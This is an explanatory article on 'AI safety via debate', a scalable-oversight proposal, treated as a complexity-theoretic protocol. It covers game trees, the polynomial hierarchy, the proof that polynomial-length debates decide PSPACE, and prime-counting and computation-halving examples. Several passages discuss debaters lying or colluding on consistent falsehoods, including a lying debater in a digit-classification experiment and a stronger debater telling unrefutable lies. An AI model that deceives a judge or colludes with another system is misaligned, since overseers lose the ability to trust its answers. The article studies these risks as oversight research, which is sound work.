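# Debate as a complexity-theoretic protocol: fixed-length debates, delayed loss and PSPACE

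## The debate game, the judge and the complexity classes

AI safety via debate, or simply debate, is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge weaker than either of them, and the judge's choice of winner becomes the training reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They also described an idealised version using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In this version, a fast but limited algorithm acts as the judge, and debates of polynomial length settle exactly the problems in a large class called PSPACE.

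Debate is meant for tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or to judge unaided. A person can show a robotic gripper how to pick up a block, and the machine can learn by imitation. Few people could demonstrate a backflip through the controls of an unfamiliar robot, but anyone can watch one and say whether it went well. In harder tasks, even a full explanation does not help, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also have a hidden flaw, and so may the reply to that objection. Debate lets the two systems keep objecting and replying until the person knows enough to decide.

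OpenAI's post announcing the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gave the examples of an agent working in computer security and one coordinating a large number of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a more current example, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such an agent could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one, and an expert who read only the finished paper might never find out.

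### The rules

The simplest form of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

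The debaters are conventionally called Alice and Bob. Each statement by a debater is a move, and the length of the debate is the number of moves. For a human judge, Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

Theorists mostly work with yes-or-no questions, where Alice defends "yes" and Bob defends "no". *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets Alice's reward to the probability that the judge accepts her answer, and Bob's to one minus that probability. The rewards always sum to 1, so the two cannot both gain by agreeing on a falsehood. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because, without a prior definition of honesty, the pair could collude on lies that sound consistent.

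### Game trees and optimal play

All possible debates about a question form a game tree, with the question as the root, each possible move as a branch, and each finished debate as an endpoint that the judge scores for Alice or Bob. The value of the tree is the result under optimal play, where each side plays the best move available against every reply.

Working backwards from the endpoints gives the value. Suppose a debate has three moves, by Alice, Bob and then Alice again, with two options at each move. Its tree has eight endpoints.

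| Alice opens | Bob replies | Winner if Alice closes Left | Winner if Alice closes Right | Value before Alice closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Alice | Bob | Alice wins |
| Left | Right | Bob | Bob | Bob wins |
| Right | Left | Bob | Alice | Alice wins |
| Right | Right | Alice | Bob | Alice wins |

Alice makes the last choice, so she wins any row with at least one winning endpoint for her, as the final column shows. Bob makes the choice before that. If Alice opened Left, he replies Right and wins. If she opened Right, she wins whichever way he replies. Alice therefore opens Right, and the tree has the value "Alice wins" under optimal play, even though Bob wins at five of the eight endpoints.

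The general rule is short. A position where Alice moves is a win for her if some next position is a win for her. A position where Bob moves is a win for her only if every next position is. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012), in *Complexity Theory*, give this same rule as the definition of acceptance for an alternating Turing machine, a theoretical computer that switches between steps where one successful continuation is enough and steps where all continuations must succeed. (Li and colleagues trace the use of such players before a polynomial-time verifier back to work on these machines by Chandra and others in 1981.) Write *q* for the question, *H* for the judge's algorithm, and let *H* output 1 when Alice wins. Then Alice has a winning strategy in the three-move debate exactly when

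∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 1,

that is, when there is an opening *x*₁ such that for every reply *x*₂ there is a closing statement *x*₃ that makes the judge accept.

A real tree is far too large to work through in this way. With two options at each of 100 moves, it has 2¹⁰⁰ endpoints, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The judge sees only one endpoint, but if both players play perfectly, its result is the value of the whole tree. Suppose Alice can force a win from the current position. On her turn, at least one move preserves the forced win, and she plays it. On Bob's turn, every move preserves it. The forced win therefore lasts through the final move, and Alice wins. The same argument applies to Bob when he can force a win.

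All of this depends on how well the debaters play. If Alice opens Left by mistake in the small tree, Bob can force a win, and the judge will reach the wrong conclusion about the root despite scoring the ending correctly. The transcript may not reveal the mistake. One line of play between strong but imperfect players is evidence about the tree, and the evidence is better the less often they err.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If the judge could rank any two destinations correctly, the debate could stop after these two answers. If Alice named anything but the best destination, Bob would name a better one and win, so she would have to open with the best one. A judge working alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best of 1,000 destinations, but a judge of this debate would need only one.

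But this judge does not know everything relevant. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second move, before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska after the third, before hearing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels sure, until a debater sees no way left to change the judge's mind and resigns.

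The debate leaves out most of what could be said, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the merits of Hawaii. If Alice uses her second statement to switch to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule makes sense for debaters who already know their best line of argument, and it keeps the debate to one path through the tree, though it would be harsh in a conversation where people learn from each other.

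Board games already have the form of a debate. A novice cannot tell whether a strong player's move in Go was good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that one can treat any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it. It also notes that only a small number of problems come in that form by default. For the rest, someone has to design the game.

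### The complexity classes

How much such a game can settle depends on what the judge can compute. Complexity theorists measure computing time against the size of the question, *n*, which is the number of symbols needed to write it down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential time allows growth like 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. By convention, polynomial time counts as feasible, and the judge in a debate is a polynomial-time algorithm unless stated otherwise.

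On this measure, the size of a number is how many digits it has. According to the encyclopedia entry *Computational Complexity Theory*, 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A method that counts one by one up to its input therefore takes exponential time.

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved with a given amount of time or memory. Five of these classes matter for debate.

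| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time | Do two given whole numbers have a common factor above 1? |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can some choice of true and false for its variables make a given logical formula true? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves it with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can Black force a win from a given position in Go on an *n* × *n* board, if play stops after *n*² rounds? |
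| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves it in exponential time | Can White force a win from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board, with no limit on the number of moves? |
| NEXP | Every yes-answer has a proof, possibly of exponential length, that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Does some input make a given program answer "yes" within *t* steps, where *t* is a number in ordinary digits? |

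The example for P is Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. For two numbers of 100 decimal digits, it needs at most about 500 divisions. In the NP example, a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Every known method for finding a satisfying assignment takes exponential time in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed one by filling in the values. In the NEXP example, the time limit is written in binary, so a limit of 2ⁿ takes only about *n* digits to write, and the program may run for exponentially many steps. If a limit of *t* steps had to be written as a row of *t* strokes, the problem would be in NP.

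Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXP.

The first inclusion holds because a problem that an algorithm can solve quickly needs no proof. The second holds because a machine can try every possible short proof in turn, reusing the same memory, which takes a lot of time but little space. For the third, a machine with *s* bits of memory has about 2ˢ different states and would loop forever if it returned to an earlier one, so if it halts, it does so within about 2ˢ steps. The last inclusion holds for the same reason as the first, with exponential time in place of polynomial time.

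Much less is known about which inclusions are strict. The hierarchy theorems, which show that sufficiently more time lets a machine solve more problems, prove that P differs from EXPTIME and that NP differs from NEXP. It follows that at least one of the first three inclusions in the chain is strict, but nobody has proved it for any particular one. Theorists widely expect all of them to be strict. Still, no theorem excludes P = PSPACE, and in that case the judge could answer alone every question that a debate of polynomial length can settle. The added power of debate therefore rests on a conjecture, though a very well-supported one. (Irving and colleagues print one inclusion, of the class of counting problems #P in PSPACE, as strict. That too is unproven.)

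### Moves, statements and transcripts

Each move in a debate is one statement by a debater. A debate can be short because it has few moves, because each statement has few symbols, or because the whole transcript has few symbols. The length of the transcript limits what the judge can read.

The usual model keeps both the number of moves and the length of each statement polynomial in *n*, the size of the question, so the transcript is polynomial too. For a question of 100 symbols, a debate of 100 moves with 1,000 symbols each produces a transcript of 100,000 symbols, which an algorithm can read easily. Limiting only the number of moves would not be enough, because Alice could write a statement of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols in a two-move debate, and no polynomial-time judge could read it all. The judge's time must also be polynomial in *n*. If it were only polynomial in the size of the transcript, debaters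 could give the judge exponential time by writing exponentially long statements.

"Polynomial" describes how the length of a debate grows with the size of the question. A debate with *n* moves for a question of size *n* has polynomial length, while one with four moves for every question has fixed length. Papers also count rounds differently. In Irving and colleagues, each round is a single statement, so *n* rounds contain *n* statements. In Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, each side makes a statement in every round, so a debate of length *n* contains 2*n* statements. The judge need not read the whole transcript, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) treats the number of queries the judge makes to it as a separate resource.

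### What the model idealises

The model simplifies the debaters, the judge and the evidence.

- The debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues state this openly, and later theorists have worked on debaters with limited computation. Lechner and colleagues doubt that extra computing power is the right picture of an AI's advantage at all. They argue that no physical machine is likely to solve the hardest instances even of NP problems, and that an AI will more likely know things about the world that people have not learned.
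- Play is perfect. In practice training has to find good play, and OpenAI acknowledged that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, had worked for Go and other games without any theoretical guarantee. The debaters should also be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute.
- The judge is a fixed algorithm that both debaters know and that makes no errors.
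- The facts are within reach. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never gets to see the coin.

Lechner and colleagues examine the third of these assumptions. When debaters have to infer the judge's standard from its verdicts, there are problems on which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. For every constant *d* above 1, they also construct a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes when all verdicts are correct, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are corrupt. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they establish that a small rate of misjudgement can do disproportionate harm, but not how often it would.

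Li and colleagues have recently relaxed the assumption about the judge in another way. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a person's verdict on a small question. Nobody then has to write the person's standard as code, but the oracle still gives one definite answer to each question.

Outside the model, the case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Within the model, little needs testing, because the theorist chooses the judge's algorithm so that the side with the right answer has a winning strategy, and a debater without computational limits will find it.

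The evidence in "AI safety via debate" was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels of each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Without the commitment, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not show false ones, so the experiment is more relevant to slanted evidence than to false statements.

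*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises later experiments with language, run in 2023 and 2024, in which the judges were humans or language models. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human judges, many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, and an opponent evidently helps against that kind of adviser. The comparison does not test the central claim that refuting a lie takes less effort than telling one.

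## Choosing the number of moves: what debates of each length can decide

In the idealised model, the length chosen for a debate determines which problems it can settle. The formula for a three-move debate extends to any length, with one quantifier for each move, ∃ ("there is") for Alice's and ∀ ("for all") for Bob's.

In the table, Alice speaks first and every statement has polynomial length. Q is ∃ if Alice makes the last move and ∀ if Bob does.

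| Moves | Alice can force a win exactly when | Problems that such debates decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃*x*₁ *H*(*q*, *x*₁) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| 3 | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 1 | Σ₃P |
| a fixed number *k* | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ … Q*x*ₖ *H*(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 1 | ΣₖP |
| *p*(*n*), for some polynomial *p* | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ … Q*x*ₚ₍ₙ₎ *H*(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ₍ₙ₎) = 1 | PSPACE |

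With no moves, the judge answers alone. With one move, Alice gives a proof and the judge checks it, which is the definition of NP. With two or more moves, Bob can object. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define the polynomial hierarchy as the set of problems that can be expressed with a constant number of alternating quantifiers in front of a polynomial-time check. These are the problems that debates of fixed length can decide, and ΣₖP is the *k*th level.

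### Debates with a fixed number of moves

Suppose a list records which people in a group know each other. The question "Are there 20 people here who are all strangers to one another?" takes one move, since Alice can name them and the judge can check every pair. The question "Is 20 the size of the largest such set?" has no obvious short proof, but a two-move debate settles it. Alice names 20 mutual strangers, and Bob tries to name 21. As Arora and Barak note, Bob could also speak first, because neither list depends on the other.

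In other problems the reply does depend on the statement before it. One example is deciding whether a long logical formula has an equivalent of at most 50 symbols. Alice writes down a short formula, and Bob looks for values of the variables on which the two formulas differ. Bob can't begin until he has seen Alice's formula. According to Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005), Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer arrived at the hierarchy in 1972 while trying to classify a close relative of this problem, the set of formulas that have no shorter equivalent. In a debate about that problem, Bob can open by proposing a shorter formula, and Alice replies with values on which it differs from the original.

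ΠₖP is the class of problems that *k* moves can decide when Bob goes first. Π₁P, also known as coNP, contains the problems whose no-answers have short proofs. Σₖ₊₁P contains both ΠₖP and ΣₖP, because the judge can ignore one of the *k* + 1 statements. Ignoring Alice's first statement leaves a *k*-move debate that Bob opens, and ignoring the last statement leaves one that Alice opens.

A natural problem with three moves comes from machine learning theory. Suppose a short program describes a family of sets. Are there *k* items such that, for every selection from them, some set in the family contains the selected items and none of the others? This is equivalent to whether the family's "VC dimension" is at least *k*. Alice names the *k* items, Bob selects some of them, and Alice names a set in the family that matches his selection. The judge runs the program to check. Fortnow lists this problem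 as complete for the third level, so every other problem in Σ₃P can be translated into it in polynomial time. If two moves were enough for this problem, they would be enough for the whole third level.

Only changes of speaker count towards the length. Ten statements in a row by Alice count as one long statement, and the problem is still in NP. To estimate the length a question needs, one can write it with "there is" and "for all" phrases and count the alternating phrases. "Is there a delivery schedule such that, whichever suppliers fail, there is a repair within budget?" has three, so three moves are enough. This count is an upper limit, since a cleverer phrasing may have fewer.

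### What happens when a debate is one move too short

The following formula is small enough to check by hand. Its variables take the values 1 (true) and 0 (false).

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*)

Read as a debate, it has three moves. Alice chooses *x*, then Bob chooses *y*, then Alice chooses *z*. The judge puts these values into the three brackets and declares Alice the winner if all three brackets are true.

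| Alice's *x* | Bob's *y* | Winner if Alice then says *z* = 0 | Winner if Alice then says *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | Alice | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | Bob | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | Alice | Bob |

Alice should open with *x* = 1, since after *x* = 0 Bob would choose *y* = 0 and make the first bracket false. After Bob chooses *y*, she sets *z* to the opposite value. This makes the other two brackets true, so she wins and the formula is true.

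Now remove the third move and have Alice announce *x* and *z* together before Bob speaks. The formula becomes ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*, followed by the same brackets. Alice has to commit to a column of the table before Bob picks a row. If she says *z* = 0, Bob answers *y* = 0 and the second bracket is false. If she says *z* = 1, he answers *y* = 1 and the third is false. Bob wins whatever she does, although the judge applies the same test as before. (After *x* = 1, the remaining brackets require exactly one of *y* and *z* to be true. The textbook page *PSPACE-Complete Problems* uses that two-variable formula to show the same effect of order.)

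The judge could not detect the problem from the shorter transcript. The judge sees a complete set of values, finds a false bracket and correctly names Bob the winner of the game, but that game was the wrong one for the question.

The example does not prove that this question needs three moves, because a judge could check all eight endpoints and answer without a debate. A claim that a problem needs debates of a certain length is about questions of every size, and is much harder to prove.

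### Why polynomially many moves give PSPACE

A formula in which every variable has its own quantifier is a quantified Boolean formula. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a problem known as TQBF, for "true quantified Boolean formulas". It provides half of the proof of the main theorem:

**Debates with polynomially many moves, statements of polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.**

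Irving and colleagues state this as "DEBATE = PSPACE", but they prove only that every problem in PSPACE has a debate. The converse, that such debates decide only problems in PSPACE, is easier to prove.

**From debate to PSPACE.** If a debate has *k* moves of *ℓ* bits each and its judge needs at most *t* steps, with *k*, *ℓ* and *t* all polynomial in *n*, then a depth-first search of the game tree can find who wins under optimal play.

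1. Write down the first possible statement for every move, which gives one complete debate.
2. Run the judge on it, keep the one-bit result, and erase the judge's workings.
3. Replace the last statement with the next possible one and run the judge again, until every last statement has had its turn. The results give the value of the position before that move, by the usual rule for game trees.
4. Keep that one bit, go back a move, change the statement there, and continue in the same way until the opening position has a value.

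At any time the memory holds one transcript, one result for each move and the judge's current workings, which together take at most a constant times *kℓ* + *t* bits, a polynomial amount. But the search can take exponential time, because it may run the judge on all 2ᵏˡ transcripts (writing *l* for *ℓ* in the exponent). With 100 moves of 1,000 bits, a transcript fits in 12.5 kilobytes, but there are about 10³⁰¹⁰³ possible transcripts. Even with one bit per move there are 2¹⁰⁰, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

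The memory the search needs depends on what it stores at each level. The version for formulas in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (Bun, 2023) stores a partly filled-in formula at every level, so a formula with 100 variables and 1,000 symbols takes space for roughly 100,000 symbols. Storing one copy of the formula and the current list of values would reduce this to about 1,100. Both methods use space polynomial in the length of the formula.

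A debater could run this search before each move and always play optimally. The theorem therefore does not require debaters with unlimited memory, though they may need exponential time.

**From PSPACE to debate.** A quantified Boolean formula defines a debate in which Alice sets the variables under ∃, Bob sets those under ∀, and the judge evaluates the formula with those values. If two neighbouring quantifiers belong to the same player, that player sets both variables in one statement. It remains to show that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every problem in PSPACE into it. The depth-first search shows that it is in PSPACE, but the translation takes more work.

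Suppose a machine solves a problem in polynomial memory. Its configuration at a given moment is everything needed to continue the run: the contents of its memory, the positions of its reading heads and its internal state. If a configuration fits in *m* bits, a run that halts takes fewer than 2ᵐ steps, because it never repeats a configuration. Suppose also that the machine wipes its memory before halting, so that there is only one accepting configuration. The machine then accepts exactly when it reaches the accepting configuration from its starting one in at most 2ᵐ steps.

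Write *R*ᵢ(*A*, *B*) for "the machine gets from *A* to *B* in at most 2ⁱ steps". For *i* = 0 this is an ordinary formula of polynomial size, which checks that *B* equals *A* or follows from it in one step. For larger *i*, there must be a midpoint *M*:

*R*ᵢ(*A*, *B*) = ∃*M* [*R*ᵢ₋₁(*A*, *M*) and *R*ᵢ₋₁(*M*, *B*)].

This is correct but far too long. Each level contains two copies of the level below, so the full formula would contain 2ᵐ copies of the one-step check. A second quantifier lets both halves share a single copy:

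*R*ᵢ(*A*, *B*) = ∃*M* ∀(*C*, *D*) [if (*C*, *D*) is (*A*, *M*) or (*M*, *B*), then *R*ᵢ₋₁(*C*, *D*)].

Each level now adds only a constant times *m* symbols, and Bun gives the size of the whole formula as a constant times *m*². One can move all the quantifiers to the front, because the "if" part contains none of the lower levels' variables. For *m* = 100, the first version would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ copies of the one-step check. The second has 100 levels with 300 bits of variables each, or 30,000 bits.

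In the corresponding debate, Alice states the midpoint of the computation and Bob chooses which half to dispute. This protocol is called halving. If Bob names a pair of configurations that are not the endpoints of either half, the "if" part is false, so the implication is true and Alice wins. For a machine with 100-bit configurations, the debate takes 200 moves, even if the machine runs for nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Given a question *q*, the judge builds the formula for *q*, fills in the debaters' statements and evaluates the result, all in polynomial time, which completes the proof.

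The theorem is much older than AI debate. In *Alternation* (1981), which combined two conference papers from 1976, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that alternating Turing machines, which switch between "there is" steps and "for all" steps, can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve in polynomial memory. They also showed that an ordinary machine with about *T* units of memory can simulate an alternating machine that runs for *T* steps. An alternating machine takes time on the order of *S*² to reproduce a computation that uses *S* units of memory, because it has to guess about *S* midpoints and each takes about *S* steps to write down. With polynomial memory and unlimited time, alternating machines can solve the problems in EXPTIME, the class associated with games of exponential length.

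Fortnow stated the result as a game 13 years before the debate proposal. Two players alternately write bits for a polynomial number of steps, a fixed polynomial-time judge determines the winner, and deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems to play such a game, with a person as the judge.

### How much each statement may contain

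A debate with a very short transcript can decide only what the judge could decide alone. If the whole transcript has at most *c* × log₂ *n* bits, for some constant *c*, there are at most about *n*ᶜ possible transcripts. The judge can test every one and work backwards through the tree of moves. This takes polynomial time, so the debate decides only problems in P. For a question of 1,000 symbols and *c* = 3, the transcript has about 30 bits and the judge has about a billion cases to check.

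Replacing a billion runs of the judge with one debate could still save a lot of time in practice. The debate over 1,000 holiday destinations saved the judge time in this way, but it didn't let the judge decide problems outside P, because naming a destination takes only 10 bits.

| Moves | Bits in each statement | Problems that such debates decide |
|---|---|---|
| any fixed number | up to a constant times log *n* | P |
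| up to a constant times log *n* | 1 | P |
| 1 | polynomial | NP |
| a fixed number *k* | polynomial | ΣₖP |
| polynomial | 1 | PSPACE |
| polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE |

Debates with the same number of bits can differ in what they can decide, depending on how the bits are divided into moves. If Alice writes all *n* bits in one statement, the debate stays within NP. Debates reach PSPACE if the debaters take turns writing one bit each, for polynomially many turns. Debates with about log₂ *n* moves of log₂ *n* bits each fall between these cases and the logarithmic ones. They have roughly *n* to the power log₂ *n* possible transcripts, or about 10³⁰ for *n* = 1,000, so enumerating them takes more than polynomial time, though far less than 2ⁿ.

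The delivery schedule shows how the size of one statement can change the number of moves needed to decide a question. If any combination of suppliers may fail, there are exponentially many combinations, so Alice has to wait for Bob to name one before she gives a repair. If only one supplier may fail at a time, Bob's statement is the name of a single supplier. Alice can then list a repair for each supplier along with her schedule, and the judge can check them all. This reduces the debate from three moves to one, so the question is in NP.

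Chandra and colleagues' results also cover long debates in which the game has very little state. If a logarithmic number of bits can describe any position, alternating machines solve exactly the problems in P, however many moves they make. There are only polynomially many positions, so an ordinary algorithm can label each one as won or not won and update the labels until nothing changes. A long debate gets its power from the judge's ability to hold the debaters to their earlier statements.

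### Whether extra moves really add power

Nobody has proved that any level of the polynomial hierarchy differs from the next. If it never mattered who opened a debate of *k* moves, so that ΣₖP = ΠₖP, the hierarchy would collapse to level *k*. In a debate of *k* + 1 moves that Alice opens, Bob starts the remaining *k* moves. By assumption, a *k*-move debate that Alice opens can decide the same question as those remaining moves. Using it gives Alice two statements in a row, which merge into one and leave *k* moves in total. Repeating the argument shortens any longer debate of fixed length to *k* moves.

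Debates of *k* moves are therefore weaker than longer fixed-length debates exactly when the hierarchy does not collapse to level *k*. Most theorists believe it does not collapse to any level. Arora and Barak point out that this belief is safest for small *k*, because a collapse to a low level is a stronger claim than a collapse to a high one. So the case for adding a third move rests on a safer conjecture than the case for adding a 21st.

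Debates of polynomial length can decide every problem in PSPACE, but debates of *k* moves cannot unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to level *k*. Even if it does collapse, they might not. If every problem in PSPACE had a debate of some fixed length, possibly a different length for each problem, then a single length would be enough for all of them. This is because TQBF would have a debate of some length *k*, and every other problem in PSPACE translates into TQBF.

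Whether Alice has a winning last statement is a question in NP, so if P = NP, the judge could answer it without hearing her, and her last move would be unnecessary. The same goes for Bob's last move. The judge could then remove any fixed number of moves one by one, and the whole hierarchy would collapse to P. It doesn't follow that P = PSPACE. Suppose that removing a move squares the judge's running time. Removing ten moves raises it to the power of 1,024, which is impractical but still polynomial, while removing *n* moves raises it to the power of 2ⁿ, which is no longer polynomial. The difference between a fixed and a growing number of moves could therefore matter even if P = NP.

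Counting problems, such as finding how many assignments make a formula true, give a reason to let the length of a debate grow. Fortnow reports two results about them. Stockmeyer showed that an algorithm can estimate the count to within, say, 1 per cent, using answers to questions from the second level of the hierarchy. Yes-or-no questions about that estimate are in the third level, so three moves are enough to settle them. Seinosuke Toda showed that an algorithm given exact counts could solve every problem in the hierarchy. If a debate of fixed length could settle exact counts, the hierarchy would collapse, so someone who needs an exact count should expect the length to grow with the size of the question.

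All these statements concern a rule that assigns a debate length to questions of every size. A single debate of ten moves doesn't belong to a complexity class, and someone setting one up can't use the theorem to determine whether ten moves are enough for a question of known size.

### The choice of judge and the limits of the analogy

In the theorem, the theorist picks a judge after someone names a problem in PSPACE. The order matters because a judge that works for one problem may not work for another. A judge that can only score finished games of Go cannot settle a question about chess. A judge that always declares Alice the winner also runs in polynomial time, but its verdicts are uninformative however many moves the debate has.

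TQBF weakens this requirement, because one judge who can evaluate formulas is enough for every problem in PSPACE. But somebody must first translate each question into a formula, and the translation starts from a program that solves the problem. There is no such program for deciding whether a contract is fair. With a human judge, we start from the judge instead, and find out by experiment which questions debates before that judge can settle.

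Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier with access to random numbers can check every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover of unlimited power. Problems with a precise mathematical definition therefore don't require a second debater to reach PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a better argument for having two debaters than debate's equivalence to PSPACE does. Once the computation depends on a black box, such as a person's judgement, Shamir's theorem is false in general, and competition between provers can make up for the loss. The midpoint argument still works in that setting because it ends with a single step of the computation. If that step consists of asking a person something, the judge can check it by asking the person.

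Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They intend the analogy to show that the judge's feedback need not be what limits a trained system. They pair the levels with machine learning methods as follows.

| Moves | Class | Method in the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | NP | reinforcement learning |
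| 2 | Σ₂P | games of two moves |
| a fixed number *k* | ΣₖP | games of *k* moves |
| polynomially many | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The first two rows correspond to the robotic gripper, which learns from a person's demonstrations, and the backflip, which a person can score but not demonstrate. A system trained only on demonstrations can't outperform them, except by smoothing out unsystematic errors.

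The pairing compares what each kind of feedback could reward, not whether training would find it. The row for NP assumes that the learner finds a proof whenever one exists. Real reinforcement learning often doesn't, and a learner that never produces a good answer gets no signal from a judge who would have recognised it. The rows for games also assume that both sides play optimally. The labels in the last three rows don't mark different methods, since one self-play algorithm can train a system for games of two moves or two hundred.

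The table also omits debates that Bob opens. A person training a single system by scoring its proofs can reward it for showing that a plan has a flaw, but the claim that a plan has no flaw may have no short proof to score. In the model, testing that claim requires a debate in which Bob makes the only move. He names a flaw if he can find one, and the judge checks it. If Bob is bad at finding flaws, his failure to name one is weak evidence that the plan is sound.

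## Fitting a long computation into a short debate

Debaters can also use halving directly, with Alice stating midpoints and Bob choosing halves, without first turning the question into a quantified formula.

### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. She then has to say how many are between 1 and 32, which also determines her count for 33 to 64. Bob picks the half he disputes, and she splits that half in the same way.

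| Halving | Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 51–52 |
| 6 | 51–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 51 |

After six halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 51 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and declares Bob the winner.

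The judge only checks that each pair of figures adds up to the count in dispute, and tests one number at the end. If the total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false, because two true figures would add up to a true total. Alice can choose which half to put the extra prime in, for example by claiming 12 primes up to 32, but she can't get rid of it. If she starts with 18 and gives true counts throughout, she wins whichever halves Bob disputes.

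Bob has to choose correctly every time. If he had disputed 1–32 at the start, where Alice's count of 11 was right, she could have told the truth from then on and won even though her total was false. If only one half is false at each split and Bob picks the wrong one 1 per cent of the time, he has a 94 per cent chance of making six correct choices in a row, but only a 67 per cent chance of making 40.

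Halving saves the judge time but does not reduce the work an honest Alice must do to prepare. A debate over the number of primes up to 2ⁿ takes *n* halvings, but the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of takes slightly more than 2ⁿᐟ² steps. For *n* = 100, Alice would need about 10¹⁵ steps to prepare for 100 halvings.

### A trillion steps in 40 exchanges

A program that counts primes by going through the numbers in order has a very simple state, such as "32 numbers checked, 11 primes found" at the halfway point. For other programs, Alice has to state everything the program needs to continue.

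1. Everyone knows the program and its starting state. Alice states the final state after *T* steps.
2. Alice states the midpoint, the state after half of those steps.
3. The judge checks that the midpoint has the right format for a state of this program.
4. Bob says which half is false, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on that half.
5. When only one step of the program is left, the judge runs it from the state at its start. If the result matches the state Alice gave for its end, she wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

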